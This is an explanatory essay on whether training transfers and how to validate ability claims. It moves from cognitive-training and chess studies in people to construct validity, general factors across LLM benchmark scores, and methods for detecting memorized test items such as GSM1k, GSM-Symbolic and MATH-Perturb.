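People often do better the second time they take a test, even without training. Comparing trained people with a passive control group, which simply takes the tests twice, corrects for this but not for the placebo effect. People who have spent weeks on a program that is supposed to improve their thinking may expect to do better and try harder.

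An active control group deals with this if its activity is as demanding as the training and seems as likely to help, but lacks the component being tested. For working-memory training, Gobet and Sala, in *Cognitive training*, suggest visual search tasks that get harder as the participant improves.

In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) show how much the choice of control group can matter in studies of children and young adolescents. Music lessons raised scores by 0.25 standard deviations compared with passive control groups, but by only 0.03 compared with active ones. For working-memory training, the same two comparisons gave 0.18 and 0.05 for far transfer, and 0.46 and 0.44 for near transfer to other memory tasks, so some effects remain even with active control groups.

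A control activity can also be too easy. A laboratory in Padua reported medium to large effects, including far transfer, from a memory program for older adults. Its control participants often filled in questionnaires about their lives, and Gobet and Sala think this easy activity probably explains the unusual results. Another team tested the same program against a demanding visual search task and found small near transfer and no far transfer.

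Au and colleagues (2020) compared active and passive control groups and found no meaningful difference. Gobet and Sala object that this analysis combined meta-analyses with overlapping studies, and that it mixed far transfer with near transfer, where they too find little or no placebo effect. Studies with active control groups may also be better run in other ways. If so, placebo effects explain only part of the gap, but the better methods would still be a reason to trust the smaller estimates.

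### The case for cognitive training

In 2019, 48 researchers led by Green published recommendations for better studies of cognitive training. According to Gobet and Sala, the group argued that each program will have its own pattern of effects, so a label like "brain training" is not useful. The group also said that the lack of common standards made results very hard to compare, and called for more funding for well-designed studies.

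Gobet and Sala reply that researchers should test whether programs differ rather than assume that they do. Small studies of the same effect will disagree by chance. They cite a textbook example of 30 simulated studies drawn from one population with a true correlation of 0.33, of which 19 found a significant result and 11 did not. A reader who didn't know that the studies shared a population could easily have attributed the disagreement to the age of the workers or the size of the company. Cognitive-training studies typically have about 20 people per group, but reliably detecting an effect of 0.3 takes about 175 per group.

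Another defense is that training helps only some people. Gobet and Sala answer that if the average effect is zero and some people gain, others must lose, and it makes no sense that memory exercises would damage anyone's reasoning. But this argument requires an average of exactly zero, which no study can establish. If one person in ten gained 0.3 standard deviations and the rest gained nothing, the average would be 0.03, the same average Sala and colleagues found when they pooled every far-transfer study with an active control group, before correcting for publication bias. There is no particular reason to believe such a group exists, but the averages can't rule it out.

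Schooling is stronger evidence against the idea that training never improves general abilities. Sala and colleagues accept that education has a modest but fairly consistent effect on these abilities, citing a 2018 paper by Ritchie and Tucker-Drob. They argue that if years of school do only this much, a few weeks of training will hardly do more. That seems right, but school also covers many subjects, which may be part of why it works. Or schooling may raise test scores because the tests share elements with schoolwork, such as vocabulary.

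*Transfer learning in humans*, an informal review on the forum LessWrong, lists one- or two-semester courses in statistics and decision-making that produced small to medium far transfer. Its author read only ten papers in full, so this is weak evidence.

### Why chess players do well on reasoning tests

Sala and Gobet report that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability, and that stronger players tend to score higher than weaker ones. Chess might have improved their reasoning, or people who already reason well may be more likely to take up chess and become good at it. Comparing players with non-players can't separate a training effect from this selection effect, because either could produce the gap.

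Latin once had a similar reputation for training the mind. According to an article from AFT, a US teachers' union, Latin only seemed to do this because schools encouraged their stronger students to study it.

To separate the explanations, researchers have to give chess lessons to children who did not choose them. Sala and Gobet's 2017 review found that lessons raised scores by 0.34 standard deviations overall, but only one study had an active control group, and its effect was 0.10. For the 2019 analysis, Sala and colleagues dropped 18 of the 24 chess studies, mostly because the children had chosen chess, had taken no test beforehand, or had only filled in questionnaires. After they added three other studies, the average effect was 0.13.

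Only three of these samples had active control groups. Their average effect was 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.25. Selection therefore better explains why chess players reason well, though lessons may still have a modest benefit. The evidence on music is firmer because 18 samples had active control groups. Their average effect was 0.03.

### The same trial with a language model

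Researchers can run this kind of trial on a language model by training one copy on chess and another on an equal amount of unrelated material, then comparing how each copy's scores on other subjects change. The copies start out identical, which removes the selection problem. The second copy serves as the active control group. This control is useful even though a model has no expectations about its training, because almost any post-training might teach it to write longer answers or follow a test's format, which could raise its scores in many subjects.

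It would also be worth measuring how quickly each copy learns a new task. Thorndike and Woodworth pointed out that their tests did not measure this, and that practice in one skill might help people learn another faster without making them better at it right away. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, faster learning would matter more than immediate improvement.

The null result in people does not carry over directly to language models. Sala and colleagues note that their findings strictly apply only to the people and programs they examined. Most of those programs trained one kind of activity, whereas a language model learns from thousands of domains at once. No trial has trained people that way. The closest human equivalent is probably school, which does seem to raise test scores.

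Far transfer is also hard to demonstrate in models because a model that has read much of the public internet has probably seen something related to almost any test. Suppose the copy trained on chess gets better at planning delivery routes. It may have learned to plan ahead, or the chess training may have made it more likely to use a method it had already read about. If the model already knew the method before the chess training, the copy that wasn't trained on chess should catch up when given a hint.

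## When a test score supports a claim about ability

Nobody can check a reasoning test against reasoning itself, the way they could check one ruler against another, because people show their reasoning only in what they say and do. Psychologists call an attribute like this a construct, and *construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explained how to gather that evidence for tests of traits such as anxiety, and AI researchers have begun to apply the same approach to benchmarks.

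### From a score to an ability

Cronbach and Meehl's argument has five steps:

1. A construct is an attribute that people supposedly have and that affects how they act, but that nobody observes directly.
2. Its meaning comes from the laws that connect it to other things. Cronbach and Meehl call the whole set of laws a nomological network. Some laws may connect the construct to other constructs, but at least some of the network must involve things that people can observe.
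3. Adding the claim that a test measures the construct to this network produces predictions about how scores will relate to other observations.
4. If the predictions come true, both the claim and the network gain support. Varied predictions count for more than similar ones, because a rival explanation is less likely to fit them all.
5. If a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the network may be wrong, or the study may have had a flaw. Anyone who changes the test or the theory in response needs fresh data to check the new version.

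"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives an imaginary example. Scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that the scores correlate 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense the students are and 0.68 with an existing anxiety questionnaire, but hardly at all with social class or career goals. Ambition should correlate with career goals, so it is an unlikely explanation.

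Validity is a matter of degree, and correlations can sometimes put limits on it. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge. If a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, at least 16% of the variation in its scores is unrelated to creativity. If it also correlates 0.60 with success at a laboratory problem that takes creativity, the share that reflects creativity is probably between 36% and 84%. The lower limit assumes that the test and the problem have only creativity in common.

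*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares Cronbach and Meehl's approach with later ones. The psychologist Denny Borsboom has a stricter requirement: the attribute must exist, and differences in it must cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this is too demanding for language models, because researchers have so far traced internal mechanisms mainly for narrow behaviors such as addition. But telling memorized skill from general competence is partly a question about causes. Cronbach and Meehl's approach can address it if the network includes predictions about interventions, such as what happens to the score when someone changes the questions or trains the model further.

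### Two abilities and two methods

Two tests may agree because they share a format rather than because they measure the same ability. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, therefore asked for both convergent evidence, which is agreement between different ways of measuring the same ability, and discriminant evidence, which is weaker agreement with measures of other abilities. Collecting both requires measuring at least two abilities, each with at least two methods.

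Suppose many models take a multiple-choice test and a written-answer test in each of two subjects, mathematics and law. The table gives three invented sets of correlations between the four tests.

| Pair of tests | In common | Separate abilities | Format effect | No separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math choice and math written | Ability | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Law choice and law written | Ability | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
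| Math choice and law choice | Format | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Math written and law written | Format | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Math choice and law written | Neither | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Law choice and math written | Neither | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.81 |

Campbell and Fiske require the correlations between tests of the same ability to be well above zero, higher than those between tests with nothing in common, and higher than those between tests that share only a format. The "separate abilities" column meets all three requirements. In the "format effect" column, a multiple-choice math score predicts the multiple-choice law score better than it predicts the written math score. In the "no separation" column, all the tests agree, so the math tests give no evidence of an ability specific to math. Campbell and Fiske also want the abilities to relate to each other in the same way under every method,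 but checking this takes at least three abilities.

Format effects in real data can be very large. Campbell and Fiske reprint data from 1934 in which classmates rated schoolchildren on courtesy, honesty, poise and drive. The four ratings correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.78, so classmates who thought a child was honest usually also thought the child was polite. The children also took a word-association test of the same traits, and the two measures of each trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. Some of this disagreement was noise, because the association test was unreliable. Still, someone with only the classmates' ratings might have concluded that good character is a single trait.

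A test can also fail because its scores correlate too strongly with those of a test meant to measure something else. In the 1930s the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined a social intelligence test with sections on remembering faces, judging jokes and recognizing mental states. These sections correlated 0.23 to 0.31 with each other, but 0.31 to 0.48 with sections of an ordinary intelligence test that used similar methods. The results gave no evidence of a separate social intelligence.

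### When training breaks the link

Intelligence tests often include digit span, and among people who haven't practiced, those with longer spans tend to score higher on the rest of the test. SF's trained span is no evidence about his intelligence, because he reached it with a code that untrained people don't use. Training on a test can make it invalid for the person who trained, even if it remains valid for everyone else.

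Cronbach and Meehl cite a rule for judging a test when coaching raises a pupil's score. The test is still a valid measure of intellectual functioning if the coaching also improves the pupil's intellectual work at school, but a poor one if it improves only the score.

The same rule works for a model that a developer has tuned for a benchmark. Suppose that among untuned models, each 10-point difference on a math benchmark comes with an 8-point difference on other math tests. Tuning then raises one model's benchmark score by 20 points. If its scores on the other tests rise by about 16 points, the tuning improved its mathematics about as much as a 20-point gain would normally indicate. If they rise by 2 points, most of the improvement is specific to the benchmark.

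Models trained to follow instructions show a similar pattern. *SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 81 such models with their base models and estimated how well each model had mastered 100 skills, on a scale from 0 to 1. Mastery rose by 0.126 on average for skills that come mainly from IFEval, a test of following precise instructions such as word limits. For skills from MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning about stories, average mastery fell in every model family. Of the 14 skills with statistically clear changes, 11 improved, and most of those involved following instructions.

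The gain on IFEval may well be real, because the training was meant to make models follow instructions, but it does not support a claim about reasoning. This gain alone could raise an average score that includes IFEval, and readers might mistake the rise for a general improvement.

Developers tune models for many kinds of task, whereas SF practiced only one, so fewer untouched tests remain for comparison. Even a developer who never trains on a benchmark's questions may keep the training methods that raise its score and drop the others, gradually specializing the methods for that benchmark. The analogy with SF is therefore most convincing when one score jumps and scores on related tests the developer didn't tune for hardly move.

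### How designers defend their benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how designers of language-model benchmarks support their claims. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from 2020 to 2024, and narrowed them with a keyword search and automated screening. Then 29 experts examined the remaining papers by hand and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

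| What designers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared it with benchmarks for similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

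Nearly half of the definitions were for concepts that researchers define in conflicting ways or have no clear definition for. Only about a third of the papers compared their benchmark with others that test similar abilities, the simplest form of convergent evidence. These percentages are somewhat uncertain because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference.

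Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define the ability and its parts, keep other demands such as strict answer formats from affecting the score, and choose questions that represent the whole task. They should explain the weaknesses of any data they reuse, prepare for contamination, and use statistics to compare models. Finally, they should study the models' errors and argue explicitly that the score reflects the ability.

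The choice of questions can limit what a test score predicts. For example, contestants in AIME, a mathematics competition, can't use calculators, so the exam's writers pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on these questions doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers.

GSM8K's designers attribute the difficulty of its word problems to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues consider the benchmark a generally valid test of school mathematics. But a model can fail a problem because it misread the text, so they would measure reading comprehension and reasoning separately. They also want a clearer account of how school math relates to logical reasoning in general before anyone uses the score as evidence of general reasoning ability.

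A benchmark that follows all eight recommendations can still lose its validity, since developers can start training for it the day after its release. Psychology doesn't have a consistently better record of validating its measures. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and that the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown.

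### Correlations across thousands of models

Researchers can look for convergent and discriminant evidence after benchmarks come out, because many models have scores on the same tests. Freiesleben points out that this is easier than in psychology, where the same people would have to take dozens of tests. Researchers usually use factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions that would explain the correlations between scores. If a single dimension accounts for much of the correlation, they call it a general factor. The best-known example is *g*, the general factor in human intelligence tests, which the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904.

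Several studies have found that a single dimension accounts for much of the variation in language models' scores. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles about logic, language and common sense. Kearns also reviews earlier work by Burnell and colleagues, by Ilić and Gignac, and by Ruan and colleagues. Arda and colleagues cite another study, metabench, which covered six benchmarks.

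| Study | Models | Average correlation between tests | Share of variation in the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 0.56 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 0.73 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues, 2024 | 77 | Not given | About 80% |
| metabench, 2025 | About 5,000 | Not given | 79% |
| Kearns, 2026 | 4,395 | 0.64 | 72% |

The figures in the last column are only roughly comparable, because some studies report a share of all the variation in scores, while others report a share of the variation that the tests have in common.

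Ilić and Gignac first tried to group the tests by abilities from a theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but that model did not fit the data acceptably. Their final model had one factor that affected every test, which they named artificial general ability, and a smaller one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

Kearns concludes from such failures that researchers can't transfer a whole theory of human abilities to language models. Freiesleben would still start from the human theory, because people who read that a model is good at reasoning will expect the same things from it as from a person who reasons well. These positions are compatible, because researchers can derive predictions from the human theory and treat a failed prediction as a reason not to describe a model's score in human terms.

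Kearns also argues that the dominant factor mostly reflects model size, the number of adjustable values, or parameters, in a model. The models ranged from under 1 billion parameters to over 140 billion, and larger ones generally did better on everything. To allow for this, Kearns built a structured capabilities model, in which size affects several abilities, and those abilities affect the scores along an S-shaped curve. Three factors then replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

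This is weaker evidence against a general ability than it appears. Kearns also fitted the S-shaped version without size and found nearly the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. Changing the shape of the curve, rather than adding size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Size accounted for only 47% of the variation in that factor. After Kearns removed the effect of size from each task's scores, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial. Some of the remaining correlation could come from differences in training data.

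Even if the factor correlates with model size, it could still be an ability. Children's vocabulary, for example, is an ability that grows with age. If larger models are better at reasoning, removing the effect of size also removes some of the differences in reasoning.

The 19 tasks are also all multiple-choice, and the software scored every model the same way. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, Kearns measures several abilities with only one method, so the shared format could account for some of the correlation.

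To look for evidence of more specific skills, Arda and colleagues had a language model list the skills that each of 9,523 questions requires, grouped the results into 100 skills, and estimated each skill in 3,811 models. After they adjusted for overall accuracy, a model's estimated mastery of a skill still correlated 0.35 on average with its accuracy on new questions for that skill. When they shuffled which new questions belonged to which skill within each benchmark, the correlation was 0.22, so some of it did not depend on the particular skill. When they adjusted for accuracy on 38 subtasks instead of overall accuracy, the correlation without shuffling was 0.02. The skill estimates therefore added information beyond overall accuracy, but hardly any beyond the subtask scores.

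### A general factor without general competence

A set of tests can have a strong general factor even if nobody who takes them has a general ability, as the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in reply to Spearman in 1916. If the mind contains many small, independent elements and each test draws on a random sample of them, the tests will correlate because their samples overlap. If every test uses 80% of the elements, the expected correlation between two tests is 0.8.

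Language models could produce the same result without any overlap between tests. Suppose there is a large pool of narrow skills, and having one never helps with another. Each model has a share $p$ of the pool, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 across models. Two tests each check 100 skills, with no skill on both.

A model with a larger share will tend to do better on both tests. Differences in share contribute a variance of $0.1^2 = 0.01$ to each test's scores. Luck also matters, because a test may happen to include more or fewer of the skills that a particular model has. For a model with share $p$, this adds a variance of $p(1-p)/100$, which averages $0.24/100 = 0.0024$ across the models. Only the differences in share affect both tests, so the correlation between them is

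$$r = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.0024} \approx 0.81$$

If the same models took seven such tests, the largest dimension would account for about 83% of the variation. Ruan and colleagues found about 80% with seven real benchmarks. Yet every model in the example is a collection of narrow skills, and training a model on a new skill would not improve its other skills.

Real models might differ in how many narrow skills they have because a larger model trained on more text could pick up more patterns about law, chemistry and everything else. The link between the general factor and model size is therefore what we would expect whether larger models store more patterns or have more general competence.

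The strength of a general factor also depends on which models are in the sample. If the standard deviation in the example were 0.02 instead of 0.1, the correlation would be only about 0.14. A leaderboard that mixes tiny models with huge ones tends to show a strong general factor, while a comparison of the ten best models may show a weak one. A weak factor among the best models would not mean they lack general competence, since they could all be about equally competent.

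Thomson's argument shows that correlations between scores can't establish whether language models have general competence or are collections of narrow skills. An experiment could, because general competence should help a model with skills it has never practiced.

### What an index can still predict

Correlated benchmarks are useful even if no general ability lies behind them. For example, the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Critics can apply Thomson's argument that scores can correlate without a general ability to any such index, but its defenders can reply that an index only has to predict performance.

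In the example with narrow skills, a model's score on one test predicts its score on the other well. If a model gets 70% on one test, the best guess for the other is 66%, with a typical error of about 7 points. We can make that prediction without knowing whether the models have a general ability.

In Kearns's results, real scores can also predict other scores. Kearns left out each of the 19 tasks in turn, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and used the weaker models' results on the missing task to predict those of the top 20%. The structured capabilities model had an average squared error of 1.16. The method of Ruan and colleagues, which does not take size into account, had an error of 1.47, but the difference was not statistically significant. Predictions from model size alone had an error of 3.56 and were worse than both methods on every task, so the scores contain useful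 information that size does not, whatever they measure.

Predicting across whole benchmarks is harder. Arda and colleagues trained their system on three benchmarks and left out MuSR and IFEval. For each question in those two benchmarks, the system used its skill estimates to pick the model most likely to answer correctly.

| Way of choosing a model | Correct on MuSR | Correct on IFEval |
|---|---|---|
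| At random | 41.5% | 43.7% |
| Strongest overall on the training questions | 46.7% | 73.1% |
| By estimated skills for each question | 47.0% | 41.0% |

This experiment tested whether the skill estimates predict results on a new benchmark, not whether the models can transfer their skills. Arda and colleagues describe the transfer to MuSR as intact, and the reasoning skills it requires do overlap with those in the training benchmarks. But on MuSR the system did no better than if it had always picked the strongest model, and on IFEval it did slightly worse than chance. Fourteen of IFEval's 62 skills had no training questions, but that can't fully explain the result, because only 23% of IFEval's questions involved any of those skills.

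The strongest model overall did far better than chance on IFEval, although nobody had used IFEval to choose it. The crude overall ranking therefore worked on a new benchmark where the detailed skill profile failed. One model is weak evidence, but the result suggests that an overall score can be useful for unfamiliar tests even when nobody knows exactly what it measures.

Training on the test can still ruin the prediction. Suppose a model has 60% of the skills in the imaginary pool, and its developer trains it on one test until it can do 95 of its 100 skills. The correlation among untuned models predicts a score of 86% on the other test, but the model will get about 60%. Averaging ten tests limits the damage, because tuning for one test raises the average by only 3.5 points, but it gives no protection if the developer tunes for all ten.

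The prediction can also fail for work unlike the benchmarks, because a model with 90% of the skills they test could have none of the skills that the work needs.

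## Fresh and reworded test questions

A model that has memorized the answers to a test should do worse on new questions of the same kind. Evaluators can write such questions themselves, collect questions published after the model's training ended, or change the details of old ones. The new questions have to be as hard as the old ones, because otherwise a lower score is weak evidence of memorization.

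### Newly written questions

OpenAI published GSM8K, the benchmark of school mathematics problems, in 2021, so later models may have trained on its questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built a matching test called GSM1k in four steps:

1. Writers looked at three GSM8K problems and made up new ones that needed a given number of calculations. They did not use language models.
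2. Other people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team dropped any problem where the two answers differed.
3. After a further quality check, the team removed problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K. This left 1,205 of the original 2,108.
4. The team kept the problems private so that developers could not train on them.

GSM1k and GSM8K seem about equally hard. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.36 problems from GSM1k and 4.07 from GSM8K. That sample was too small to rule out a slight difference in difficulty, but Anthropic's Claude models also did a little better on GSM1k, so GSM1k probably isn't harder.

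Models scored up to about 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models dropped at almost every size, while the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so recall can't explain most of its score.

A strong model, like the imaginary System C, can have memorized many answers and still show only a small drop, because it could have solved most of those problems anyway. A model that recalls half of the answers loses 20 points on the new test if it can solve 60% of the problems without recall, but only 2 points if it can solve 96%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that something like this happened with Mistral's models, of which only the largest showed no drop. The company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone.

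Zhang and colleagues also measured how much probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's questions, because models usually assign more to text they trained on. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models, whose training data is public and contains a few GSM8K problems, assigned high probabilities but had hardly any drop. One model tuned for mathematics had a large drop even though it assigned a fairly low probability. Its developers may have trained it on material derived from GSM8K's solutions.

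If a model scores as well on the new problems in GSM1k as on GSM8K, memorization of specific test questions is a poor explanation of its score. The model could still be relying on memorized solution patterns, because the new problems need the same few operations in the same kinds of stories.

### How much of a drop could be luck

Suppose a model gets 85% on 200 old questions and 80% on 200 new ones. Each score would have been a little different with another 200 questions of the same kind. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation, and for the difference between the two scores it is

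$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{200} + \frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{200}} \approx 0.038$$

The drop of 5 points is about 1.3 standard errors. If the model were equally good at both sets, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 19% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true drop runs from about −2 to 12 points, so this is weak evidence of memorization. With around 440 questions in each set, the same drop would just reach the usual significance threshold.

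Rewording the same 200 questions makes the comparison more sensitive, because each question serves as its own control. Suppose the scores are again 85% and 80%, and the model answers 14 questions correctly only in the old wording and 4 only in the new wording. The drop is then about 2.4 standard errors. If the counts were 30 and 20, the same drop would be only 1.4 standard errors.

These formulas are approximations that become less accurate as tests get smaller. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, the usual error bars tend to make results look much more certain than they are.

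### Questions published after training ended

Writing 1,205 problems takes a lot of work. Evaluators can instead find out when a model's training data ends, collect questions that first appeared after that date, and compare the model's scores on these and on older questions from the same source. Djiré, Barr and colleagues recommend publishing benchmarks in dated versions for this reason in *Learned or Memorized?* (2026). One benchmark they used, LBPP, has 161 Python problems that were new in July 2024.

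Questions published after a model's training cutoff rule out recall only if the cutoff applies to all of its training, and developers may add newer material in post-training. A "new" question may also be a copy of an old one. The questions lose their value for models trained on data from after their publication.

Questions from the same source can get harder over time. Comparing models whose training ended at different times can help check for this. Suppose a model with data up to the end of 2024 solves 80% of a contest's 2024 problems and 66% of its 2025 problems. A second model, with data up to the end of 2025, solves 84% and 82%. If harder problems explained the first model's drop, the second model's score should have dropped by a similar amount. The first model may still have lacked something other than the 2025 answers, such as a programming method that became popular that year.

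### Reworded items made from templates

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables. They gave each variable a range and added conditions to keep the answers sensible, such as requiring a total to divide evenly. A program then filled in each template 50 times, producing 50 tests of 100 problems. Each new problem could be solved by the same method as its original.

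They tested 25 models and also made harder versions of the problems, some with two extra conditions and some with an irrelevant statement. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
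| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models match patterns from their training data rather than reason formally. Most models scored lower when the problems had new names and numbers, but many of the drops were small. To test whether the drops were significant, Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the 50 new scores with the original score as if the original score were exact. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 ICLR Blogposts article, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected that the original 100 problems are a sample too. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under this assumption, but reply that someone who truly understands a problem should solve every version of it, so treating each answer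 as a matter of chance misses the point.

All 50 new tests use the same 100 templates as the original problems, which allows a fairer comparison. Gemma 2 9B's scores on the new tests had a standard deviation of 3 points, and its original score was 7.9 points above their average. That is 2.6 standard deviations, so luck is unlikely to explain this model's drop. GPT-4o's score did not drop.

Gemma's drop could still have a cause other than recall, since the new problems had slightly larger numbers. Gemma got 98.9% of its individual calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new problems. In a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower the score by about 2 points, so the extra arithmetic mistakes explain some of the drop but probably not all.

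The irrelevant statements caused much larger drops. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". Several models subtracted the five. A model that recalled the original solution would have ignored the small kiwis, so this mistake is not a sign of item recall. School problems rarely contain useless numbers, so a model that had stored their patterns would tend to use every number. Some of the statements were also confusing. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of them, and a person might subtract the donated ones too.

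### Small edits that defeat the usual method

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, separated changes in a problem's details from changes in its method of solution. They started with 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark drawn from American high school competitions. Twelve PhD students made two separate edits to each problem, one simple and one hard. The original method still worked after the simple edit but failed after the hard one. The two edits changed equally little text, and both changed the answer.

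For example, in one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, and the task is to find the probability that three chosen at random are sitting in a row, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three speak in a certain order, and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third. This lowers the probability to 1/36, because the second speaker must be the person in the middle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated this as the original problem and answered 1/12.

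The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the 18 models.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

MetaMath's results illustrate item recall. Developers may train models on the MATH benchmark's training set but should not train them on its test set. MetaMath solved 32% of the original training problems but only 5% of the original test problems. After simple edits to the problems, it solved 7% and 8% respectively, so its advantage on the training problems disappeared.

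Stronger models did much better on the simple edits. An earlier study found that models lost 58% to 80% of their performance on MATH when the numbers changed. Of the 18 models that Huang and colleagues tested, only MetaMath lost that much. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, which work through a problem at length before answering, lost nothing. These models date from 2024, when the best models already solved about 95% of GSM8K. Recall could therefore add only a few points to a stronger model's score, and rewording school problems has become a poor test of the best models.

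All 18 models did worse after hard edits, but these edits also made the problems more difficult. Raising the degree of a polynomial, for example, can require mathematics that a model never learned. A drop of 16 points therefore doesn't show how much a model relied on memorized methods.

The models' mistakes are better evidence. Huang and colleagues read 20 errors each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all on harder versions of problems the model had solved. They attributed eight of o1-mini's errors (40%) and five of Claude's (25%) to memorized methods or assumptions that no longer applied. The percentages are rough because the samples are so small.

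Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This helped nearly every model on the simple edits. On the hard edits, it corrected some answers but made others wrong, and most models improved by less than 5 points overall. So a model can misapply a method it has just read in the prompt, as well as one it learned in training. Changed-rule tasks go further than these edits by altering a rule of the domain itself.

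### Guessing hidden answer options

Fresh questions reveal memorization only through lower scores. Evaluators can also test for it more directly by checking whether a model can complete a question from memory. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) used both approaches on MMLU, along with a web search.

One study searched the web for 513 MMLU questions, nine from each of the 57 subjects. It flagged a question as contaminated if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the search results along with the correct answer. This flagged 13.8% of the questions overall and six of the nine in philosophy (66.7%). A sample of nine is so small that the philosophy result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 93%. A question on the web also isn't necessarily in a model's training data.

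Reddy and Karmakar estimate that contamination raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points. They calculated this figure rather than measuring it, multiplying each category's accuracy by its contamination rate and then by 0.4, so the estimate depends on the 0.4 multiplier.

For each of about 100 other questions, GPT-4o wrote one paraphrase and one version that described key terms instead of naming them. Average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5% to 56.4% with paraphrases and 54.5% with descriptions. Descriptions can make a question harder even for a model that never saw the original, because the model must first work out what they refer to. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 58.8% to 67.7% on its own paraphrases, which suggests that the choice of model to write them affected the results.

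In the last experiment, Reddy and Karmakar hid one wrong answer option, told the model which option was correct, and asked for the hidden text. A model that has never seen a question is unlikely to reproduce the exact wording of a wrong answer. Five of the models did so between 13% and 21% of the time. This suggests they had seen some of the questions, but some hidden options are easy to work out. In MMLU's questions on moral scenarios, the four options are always the four ways to label two actions "wrong" or "not wrong", so anyone who sees three can supply the fourth.

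The models also filled in a missing word from the question 47% of the time on average. Reddy and Karmakar compare this with picking a word at random from the whole vocabulary, which would almost never succeed. People who have never seen a sentence can often guess a missing word from the rest of it, so this comparison makes ordinary language skill look like memory. The study's headline result, that 72.5% of questions trigger signs of memorization, includes these successes as well as partial matches for hidden options, so it is not a contamination rate. Running both tests on newly written questions would give a better baseline.

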